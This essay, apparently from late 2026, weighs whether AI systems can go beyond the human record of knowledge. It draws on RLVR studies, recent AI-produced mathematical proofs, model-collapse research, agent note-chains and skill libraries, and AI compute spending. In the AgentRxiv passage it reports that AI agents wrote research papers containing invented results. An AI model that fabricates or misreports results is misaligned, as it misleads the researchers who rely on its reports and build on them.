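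Studies that look inside models have given conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets them as reasoning behaviour that training built from scratch, although a link too weak to measure may have existed at the start. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion weights through 13 stages of training and found that its internal signs of a reasoning mistake never became clearer. They conclude that training only sharpens existing abilities. But the share of problems their model solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the share it never solved fell by more than two-fifths. That fits poorly with Yue's finding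 that training narrows a model's range. The test was also so easy for the base model that it left little room for new abilities to appear.

As of late 2026, the most reasonable reading is that this kind of training mainly sharpens existing abilities, sometimes adds new ones, and often removes others. The balance in the leading commercial models is unclear because outsiders can't run their base versions thousands of times to compare.

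Even if Yue and colleagues were entirely right, trained models could still go beyond the human record. The dispute is about how a trained model compares with its own base version, which can already write things that no person has written. If a base model would produce a correct and unknown proof once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises that to once in ten, training has only made the proof more likely, but the proof is still new to everyone. Discoveries are a more direct test of whether models have gone beyond what humans have recorded.

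### Known methods and new results

Most of the examples come from mathematics. In October 2025, GPT-5 turned out to have found existing solutions to ten Erdős problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought then that AI was most valuable for saving time on tasks such as literature searches, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Less than a year later, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

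The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether they allow a smooth flow to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that they do. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the solution. It is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches as it shrinks, and it needs a specially chosen outside force to break down. The official problem statement allows such a force. But many experts had imagined a fluid without one, and Scientific American reports that nobody knows whether the method would work in that case.

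The main ideas probably came from people. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been using a similar approach with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Buckmaster credits the key ideas to Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of a rival result. It denies that its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, but according to KSL's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math's*, it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The company also says its model solved a related problem, for the Euler equations, by completely different means from theirs. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the model can find its own approach to a problem.

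OpenAI released both a written proof and a version in Lean, but a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported in October that the two don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Readers who study the written proof to understand why the result is true may therefore be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

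On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a 79-page paper, written with help from AI, in which they claim that a fluid can break down without any outside force. By late November, nobody outside their team had checked it, and they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

The Navier–Stokes proof is best described as a new result by a known method, and it counts against the cultural view. People chose the problem and probably supplied the method, but no person had written the proof, which the agents completed in about 88 hours. The proof also weakens the catch-up argument, which allows for easy discoveries just beyond the frontier. Applying a known method to a new case is often easy, but mathematicians had left this problem open for about 90 years, so it is a poor example of an easy discovery.

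### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. They include a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can approximately solve.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related manuscripts. OpenAI also revised 14 others. At the end of November 2026, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* reported that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thinks some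 proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

The number of failures matters as much as the number of successes. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published answers to about 9% of them. The model may have solved more, because OpenAI released only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, which would show what kinds of problem the model fails to solve. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, is a stricter test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a public model, solved two of the set's 68 open problems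 within the fixed budget. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the models still fail to solve most open problems.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself posed some of the questions in the manuscripts. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, which were very specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to come up with its own problems, though people would still have decided which answers to publish. AlphaProof could create new problems only by varying ones it already had.

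A release this large would seriously challenge the cultural view even if a tenth of it turned out to be wrong. It provides less evidence about new ideas, because few of the manuscripts have been read closely enough to distinguish a new method from a skilful use of an old one.

### A combination that people had overlooked

An earlier, smaller result has received much closer scrutiny. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. In 1966, Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked how large a certain sum over such a set can be when all its numbers are large. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture for his doctorate, worked on the question for years. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof in a run without human guidance.

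Since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935, mathematicians had translated such problems into the language of probability. The model instead used the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(*q*) equals log *p* if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. Adding up its values over all the divisors of a number *n* gives log *n*. For example, the divisors of 12 that count are 2, 3 and 4, and

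log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

This is another way of saying that every number has exactly one factorization into primes. Lichtman compared the proof to a new line in a well-studied chess opening, which people had missed because of their tastes and habits.

He, Tao and several colleagues then reviewed, rewrote and extended the argument, with more help from AI models. Their method settles another question from 1966 and a revised version of a conjecture that was supposed to unify the field. It also gives a short proof of the conjecture from Lichtman's doctorate. Other AI tools translated proofs into Lean. Tao thought the model's work had revealed a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had described before, and he considered this a contribution well beyond the original problem.

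The model produced this result by combining methods that were already in the literature. Swanson also drew on published work when he linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, but here a model found the combination. This supports the threshold reply's claim that there is still a lot of unused value in text that models have already read. It counts less against the cultural view, because Farrell and colleagues expected models to reveal patterns across human knowledge, and because people recognized what the proof was good for. However, the model proved the result instead of only pointing out a pattern for someone else to investigate.

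### Looking for a new concept

New concepts from an AI would be the strongest evidence against both the catch-up argument and the cultural view. A new concept, as calculus once was, is an idea or definition that other people can use to solve problems its inventor never considered. No AI result clearly contains one yet, but there is now a serious candidate.

On 20 November 2026, the day of the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes below a given value can differ from a well-known estimate. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize this problem partly because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

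Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he says, and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert on those parts of the argument.

The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99%. But Lean can only confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Somebody also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, and by late November nobody outside the team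 had reported doing so. Mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft of a rival proof, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

Nobody yet knows whether Alpöge and Claude's proof contains a new concept, because it is too long and untidy for people to have understood it. Alpöge says the code "is full of garbage" and expects most of the argument to be unnecessary once somebody finds a simpler route. If a short, surprising idea emerges, Claude will have contributed to a kind of discovery that should be slow according to the catch-up argument and should come from people under the cultural view. The proof will instead be a new result by known methods, like the Navier–Stokes result, if it only combines a very large number of familiar techniques.

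OpenAI's further claims of 26 October are also hard to classify. It published a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a thin needle. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would limit how fast computers can solve certain problems. Experts are still working out what these results mean. OpenAI also claims to have proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, but five physicists are keeping the 1,147-page proof private until they are convinced it is correct.

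These results look like the long run of important discoveries that would count against the catch-up argument. The case against it is already strong in mathematics and would be very strong if the November proofs turn out to be correct. The results don't affect the no-waste argument, because Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, which is hardly a leap in capability without a matching increase in resources.

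### Where software cannot check the answer

Even in mathematics, Lean checks only part of what people want from a proof. Few mathematicians had doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and Maynard said that they "really wanted to know why it was true". The writing in the October manuscripts is also very uneven. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, while Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. Models trained against a checker improve at what it rewards, so it isn't surprising that their proofs are better than their explanations.

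In the natural sciences, even the credit for a discovery can be hard to establish. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and says it shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, Claude's contribution was closer to passing on culture than to adding to it. A Lean file can show that a theorem is true, but it would not settle this dispute, which is about who knew what and when. The same question remains open for Navier–Stokes.

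The most direct evidence on open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers gave AI agents the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

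Byrnes's account predicts this pattern for a system with plenty of ability and too little discernment. An agent can see that something is wrong when a program crashes, but it gets no comparable signal when an experiment fails to answer the question. However, the study covers only two projects, and authors may judge other approaches to their own question harshly. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's mathematical results. It needs repeating with newer models, more projects and judges who don't know whether a person or an AI did the work.

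Until someone does that, the evidence for discovery is strong where software can confirm an answer but weak elsewhere. It therefore challenges the cultural view much more in mathematics than in medicine, history or business. Skill at proofs may also not carry over to those fields, and Understanding AI raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

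## Whether knowledge made by AI accumulates or degrades

The AI-written proofs of 2026 can start a new stock of knowledge only if later systems keep them and build on them. In the retention model, growth depends on *f*, the fraction of knowledge that reaches the next generation, and *g*, the new knowledge that people or machines produce from each unit they inherit. AI systems can pass on what they find by producing training data for later models, leaving notes and tools for other agents, or changing their own weights.

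### When models train on model output

Model collapse is the decline that can set in when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. It works as follows:

1. A model trains on human text and then writes a new collection of texts.
2. By chance, the new collection leaves out some rare material. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and the model writes 1,000 texts. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37%.
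3. The next model sees only the new collection, so it can't learn a fact that is missing from it. If nothing but chance affects how often each fact appears, about one such fact in six survives ten generations.
4. Each model also adds errors, because its size and training method limit how closely it can match the text. Its successor learns these errors along with everything else.
5. Over many generations, the output becomes less varied and less like the original.

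*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that, in simple cases, repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output eventually makes every output identical. The researchers also tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. Later models became worse at predicting the real articles. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. But when the researchers included a random 10% of the original articles in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

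The loss of rare material matters here because every discovery starts out rare. A new proof may appear in only one document among trillions of tokens, so it is among the first things that unselective copying loses.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Developers keep the human text they already have when models write more, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding model output to existing data with replacing that data. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Errors rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous collection, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to it. Image models still got worse when new data was added to old, though much more slowly, and stopped producing details such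 as glasses.

A simple linear model explains the difference. Each generation introduces some random error. If new data replace the old, these errors add up in full. If new data are added to the old, the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the collection and add 1/*i*² to the squared error. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays below 1.65 however many generations follow. The table also shows what happens if developers discard the human data but generate a larger collection each time. It gives errors as multiples of the first model's error.

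| Generations | New data replace old | Only model output, but more each time | Model output added to human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Some researchers are less optimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work in which models still collapse when trained on a mix of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that too much accumulated model output leaves a model worse than one trained only on real data. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), models need a high enough share of real data to stay stable.

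Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. In their mathematical analysis, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for errors that grow without limit, so a model can avoid collapse and still be worse than its predecessor. The theoretical study *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* is more encouraging, since it predicts that successive learners can settle on well-structured data. But this would only stop knowledge from degrading, and a new overhang requires knowledge to grow.

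### Keeping only what passes a check

Knowledge made by AI can accumulate when something selects the good outputs. For its R1 model, DeepSeek had an earlier version write solutions to reasoning problems, discarded the wrong ones and trained on about 600,000 of the rest. AlphaProof learned from its own proofs after Lean, a proof checker, had accepted them. Selection makes rare correct solutions more common in the next round of training, which is the opposite of what model collapse does to rare material.

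In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) tried to improve four small models without an outside checker. The models solved mathematics problems separately, and a solution entered their shared memory only if all the other models accepted it. The models then ranked the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity and trained on the best. Their average score on four tests rose from 41.5% to 54.8%. Each model gained between 2.9 and 6.5 points more than it did with the best method for learning alone.

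Without the peer check, the average was 37.8%, lower than before any training. This drop supports Byrnes's view that passing ideas on without selecting them produces nonsense. The experiment also gives him some support against Pope, since the models improved with only one another as judges. But Zhuang worked mainly with mathematics, where mistakes are fairly easy to spot, and the improvement eventually plateaued. Requiring unanimous agreement also can't filter out mistakes that all the models share.

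### Notes written from notes

Agents can also pass on knowledge as text, without any training. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) used 56 small game worlds with hidden rules to measure how much of this knowledge survives. Liu compared a single agent that played eight rounds and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played one round and left a 300-character note for the next. A note of that length can state all the rules of a world, and agents that received such a note from the designer nearly always succeeded.

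All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight rounds, the chain usually did about as well as the single agent had after four, and it had gained 19% to 48% less than the single agent.

A body of knowledge can stop growing even when most of it is retained from one note to the next. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 89% of the correct facts in one note were still correct in the next, and 14% of the missing facts appeared. If those rates stay constant, gains and losses balance when the notes contain about 56% of the facts. Liu found that the notes levelled off at 50% from the fifth round, although the chains' scores were still rising slowly.

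Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. When the writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, a note of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, on the worlds where they had lost most. When the next agent received the record itself, there was no clear loss. According to Liu, some rules take several rounds to work out. An agent that has seen only one round doesn't know which observations matter, so it leaves them out, and later agents can't combine them.

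Keeping the logs is an easy remedy that preliterate people didn't have, but agents still have to find the relevant records once the logs no longer fit in a context window.

### Shared skills and papers

Developers now give agents "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and examples. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that skills written by people raised the average success rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. When agents wrote their own skills before starting, their success rate fell by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Some of these skills were wrong but confidently worded, and in other cases the agent never found the skill it had written. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also reports that self-written skills rarely improved accuracy on financial tasks.

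That weakness may already be disappearing. *Skill∞* (October 2026) reports a success rate of 60.7% with automatically optimized skills, compared with 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills, and 42.9% with self-written skills. AI systems can therefore produce better instructions than people do, but apparently not in a single attempt.

A larger library is also harder to use and to extend. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents perform worse when they have to pick out the useful skills from distracting ones. In *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026), a system added skills to deal with its remaining failures, but accepted fewer as the rounds went on. The library stayed well below its limit of 50 because the system ran out of new skills to add.

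In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built a server where teams of AI agents could read one another's research papers. The teams looked for better ways to prompt GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to solve 500 mathematics problems. One team wrote 40 papers and raised the score from 70.2% to 78.2%. When agents couldn't read their earlier papers, the score stalled at about 73% to 74% after some ten papers. Three teams that shared their work wrote 120 papers in total and reached 79.8%. Tripling the number of papers added only 1.6 points, though the early gains came much sooner.

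Some of these gains may be luck, because the researchers measured every new record on the same 500 problems. The single team's best method was mainly a variation on existing ones and raised scores by an average of only 3.3% across five models and four tests. Some papers also contained invented results, so people had to check the programs before accepting a score. Otherwise, later teams could have built on those results.

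In the longest of these experiments, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *OpenKAGE*) placed three agents in separate copies of the same Minecraft world for 30 game days and let them share lessons and programs. Over ten runs, six of the 30 agents obtained obsidian, a rock that takes a long series of steps to get, compared with two of 30 when the agents couldn't share. With so few successes, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four.

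The way the agents shared their lessons also mattered, since none obtained obsidian when they exchanged them word for word instead of merging them into general rules. In a new group running on a different model, seven of nine agents found diamonds after inheriting an earlier group's stock of knowledge, compared with three of nine that started with nothing. Still, the web is full of Minecraft guides, so the agents were mostly learning to do things that people had already written about.

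Other groups have had mixed results:

- In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), 16 agents searched for the highest payoff over 15 rounds. They learned from one another, but with the default set-up they succeeded in only 25% to 54% of games.
- *TerraLingua* (2026) describes simulated societies of language-model agents. The agents formed institutions and kept building on earlier creations only under certain conditions, and otherwise their societies collapsed or stalled.
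- *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that strong models invented languages that weaker models could learn but not invent, much like the chimpanzees that learned to use a box they hadn't been able to work out.

### Learning that changes the weights

Notes leave the model itself unchanged. Updating its weights after deployment could store more, but the same weights serve many skills, and training on a new task only measures the error on that task. Let *g*ₙₑw be the gradient for the new task and *g*ₒₗd the gradient for an old one. A small training step of size *η* changes the old error by roughly

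−*η* × (*g*ₒₗd · *g*ₙₑw).

The product in brackets is positive if the two tasks change the weights in similar directions, in which case learning the new task helps with the old one, but the old error rises if the directions are opposite. Pretraining mixes all kinds of text, so if a step damages an old skill, later examples soon correct it. A model that learns while in use is no longer trained on those examples.

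Developers can replay old data during training or restrict how the weights change. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) found that the changes were largest in the middle layers and in the parts that send inputs to specialised sections of a network. It proposes restricting training to changes that preserve a layer's outputs for inputs from old tasks. If the layer multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W*, these are the changes Δ*W* for which Δ*W* *x* = 0.

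The study reports a good compromise between keeping old skills and learning new ones. But the method has a built-in limit, because a layer with 4,096 inputs has only 4,096 independent directions, and each protected task leaves fewer free. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), an August survey, lists many other new methods, including replay schedules based on how quickly a model forgets.

Small losses add up, so a model that kept 99% of its old skills at each weekly update would have only 59% of them after a year. The Hope experiment with Manchu and Kalamang showed that a network can learn two languages in turn with little loss, but that is a much smaller test than having a leading model learn in thousands of workplaces for months. The alternative, saving the new data and retraining on old and new together, largely avoids forgetting but is slower and costs much more.

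Changing the models' weights still seems to help. Zhuang's models averaged 45.5% when they could consult the shared memory but not train on it, and 49.6% when they could train but had no lasting memory. With both, they reached 54.8%.

### Whether AI narrows human ideas

AI might also slow the growth of knowledge by making people's ideas more alike. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) extend Henrich's model, in which everyone copies the most skilled person and progress depends on a few lucky or inventive learners. They assume that AI brings the average learner closer to the best, which lowers *α*, but makes results more alike, which lowers *β*. They distinguish people who use AI for suggestions (as a complement) from those who let it do most of the work (as a substitute).

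The table applies their example reductions to Henrich's formula for 1,000 learners and a skill of difficulty 7. The last row is an invented alternative. The last two columns are in units of the original *β*.

| Use of AI | Cut in average error | Cut in variation | Average learner's distance from the best | Rise in top skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 6.4 | 0.49 |
| Complement | 20% | 5% | 5.1 | 1.51 |
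| Substitute | 50% | 50% | 3.2 | 0.24 |
| Substitute with more variety | 50% | 20% | 3.0 | 2.49 |

In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues, using AI as a substitute was best for the average person at first but halved long-term progress. The population that used AI as a complement overtook the one that used it as a substitute after 18 generations. Because people copied whatever worked for their neighbours, substitute use still spread through the whole population unless people learned mostly within separate groups.

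The warning depends on the numbers. In this example, light use of AI triples the rate of progress, and heavy use makes progress about five times as fast if it reduces variety less. Nobody has measured how much AI use reduces variety over several generations. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that AI help can improve individual stories while making them more similar, but such studies cover single tasks or current writing. They also acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested Henrich's model directly.

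Two further assumptions look doubtful. The model assumes that AI never contributes an idea from outside the human range, but Go players' novel moves improved most after they began studying AI programs, and openings soon went back to changing at their earlier pace. The model also measures progress by generation rather than by year. If AI halves progress per generation but lets people learn and try things three times as fast, knowledge grows faster overall. Zhong and colleagues mention this possibility but don't model it. The concern is more serious for language models than for Go programs, because language models learn to produce what people typically write, and millions of people use the same few models.

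### How the routes compare

Growth lasts only if *f*(1 + *g*) is above 1, so each value of *f* implies a minimum *g*. The estimates below are rough because a fact in a note differs from a skill in a model's weights.

| Route | *f* per generation | *g* needed for lasting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Training only on model output, for a fact in one text in 1,000 | 0.63 at first | 0.58 |
| Notes written from earlier notes | 0.87 to 0.89 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
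| Weight updates that lose 1% each time (invented figure) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full records, exact copies of programs, or model output added to human text | close to 1 | just above 0 |

AI developers can therefore solve most of the retention problem by storing everything. Human groups could not, and Pope's account of the human jump depends on how much they lost. With *f* close to 1, accumulation depends on whether the stored knowledge leads to new knowledge, and the results on that are weaker. Schmidgall and Moor's teams gained less from each additional paper, Zhuang's models reached a plateau, and the skill library with room for 50 entries ran short of new skills.

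OpenKAGE's library kept growing almost in a straight line, and by day 30 the three agents in a group shared about 132 skills. The retention model gives a straight line, rather than the upward curve of compound growth, when a group keeps everything (*f* = 1) but its old knowledge doesn't help it find more (*g* = 0).

None of these experiments has shown open-ended growth, but they were too short to rule out slow compounding. In the retention model, a population that will grow forever and one that will stop look almost the same after ten handovers, and Liu's chains had only seven. Outside the experiments, mathematics offers a more promising case. Tao and his colleagues used AI models to extend GPT-5.4 Pro's proof about primitive sets and settle further questions, though people chose which questions to pursue.

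## Whether a new accumulation would be a jump or a slope

If AI-made knowledge accumulates, the size of the gain depends partly on how much learning is now thrown away in AI development. Pope expects a modest gain because he thinks little is. He had no company accounts to test this with in 2023, but some of the figures have since come out.

### What experiments cost

Before a company trains the model it will release, it trains many others to find out which ideas work, most of which it never releases. Pope doubted that all the tuning of GPT-4 used as much computation as the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs.

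| Company | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D computing per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The OpenAI figures are rough. Epoch AI took the total from press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included a projection for the last quarter of the year. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

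Pope may have been right about GPT-4, but his guess doesn't describe OpenAI a year later. Still, most of this spending isn't waste in his sense, because researchers keep the results of an experiment after they delete the model. Some of the money also paid for synthetic data used to train later models. Spending also overstates the amount of computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

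Suppose, generously, that all of it was waste and that OpenAI could have put the whole amount into its final runs, making them about ten times larger. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has used around 100 times more computation for each numbered generation of GPT, so a factor of ten is half a generation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to ten each year. At that rate, a tenfold increase equals one to two years of ordinary progress in algorithms. It is also 10,000 times smaller than Pope's factor of 100,000 for culture.

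Pope expected little loss from training each model from scratch, because runs keep growing. If every run uses *r* times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier runs together use 1/(*r* − 1) as much as the latest. For *r* = 100 that is 1%, and for *r* = 3 it is 50%. GPT-5 was an exception, since it used less training computation than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

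### What models do for users

Kulveit's objection was about a different loss, namely whatever models work out in conversations and then forget. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai (2026) said that Google's services were processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Google doesn't publish the size of its training sets, but DeepSeek's larger V4 model trained on 33 trillion tokens. At that rate, Google processed as many tokens every seven and a half hours, or almost 1,200 times as many in a year.

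Google's newest figure covers only its API, the service through which outside developers use its models. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up from 19 billion in May. If the rest of Google's traffic grew in proportion, the total would now be about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month. Over a year, that is nearly 2,000 times the size of DeepSeek's training set.

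Both ratios are far below 100,000, and even that comparison overstates the tokens' value, because Pope's factor already assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters culture. If the same fraction of Google's tokens were useful, a year's traffic would yield between 4 and 6.5 trillion useful tokens, an eighth to a fifth of DeepSeek's training set. That would be a useful supplement, but not a new civilization's worth of experience. If traffic kept rising sevenfold a year, however, as it did up to May, even this fraction would match the whole training set by about the middle of 2027.

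The one-in-10,000 figure is borrowed from Pope, and nobody knows the true fraction. Tokens processed are a poor measure of knowledge gained. They include everything a model reads, so a long contract can count five times if a lawyer asks five questions about it. Many requests are also repetitive, and there is often no record of whether an answer was right. Even correct and original work can be mostly padding. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, Anthropic has used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, a reduction of more than 99%.

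Google also keeps some of this experience. By May its own developers were using more than 3 trillion tokens a day in its AI coding tools, about 3% of the total traffic and six times as many as in March. Pichai said this "created a powerful feedback loop" for improving the model they used. This traffic may be unusually valuable, because programmers run the code and find out whether it works.

Pope's defender argued that models use far more computation in training than in conversations. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running models for users, more than three times what it spent on final training runs but well below what it spent on all R&D computing. So the proportions he described have changed, but no ratio in OpenAI's spending is close to the factor of a million that he estimated for animals.

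Pope's broader claim therefore still holds. AI development discards more than he thought, but much less than evolution did. These figures limit how much developers could gain by saving past work, but not how much they could gain from learning algorithms that make better use of the same computation. Greenblatt expects the largest gains to come from such algorithms.

### Whether progress has slowed

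Published training sets have hardly grown since 2025, so if the catch-up argument is right, a slowdown might already be visible. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale, so even models with no tests in common can be compared.

| Model | Released | Index | Average gain per year since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
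| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

These are all OpenAI models, and other companies' models sometimes led in between. Using the best scores from any company, Epoch AI estimated a gain of about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. In September 2026, it estimated a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither estimate shows a slowdown.

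METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. In March, METR corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to 20%. It also considers results above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long, so since the spring its chart has not been able to show whether progress has slowed, continued or sped up.

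Up to that point, both measures are evidence against a plateau at the level of the human record, or at least against one that begins when good public text runs short. They are weaker evidence that models have gone beyond that record. People wrote most of the tests and already knew the answers, so a model can improve its score a lot just by catching up with experts. Some of the gain may come from text that earlier models were trained on but learned little from, and some from recordings of human work that were never on the web.

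Developers are also still building bigger models. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that the next generation of Gemini would need them, according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"* (2026). A larger network can learn much more from almost the same text, as DeepSeek's two models showed, so progress from larger models can continue for a while without new knowledge.

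Progress at the present pace is also expensive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes this pace to resources that had built up before ChatGPT appeared. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, a vast amount of text was digital, and most office work had moved to computers. The world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Some of these resources will run down, and if progress is steady only because its inputs multiply every year, it may slow when they stop multiplying. That slowdown could be mistaken for evidence for the catch-up argument, since a shortage of chips or money would slow progress whether or not any culture was left to copy.

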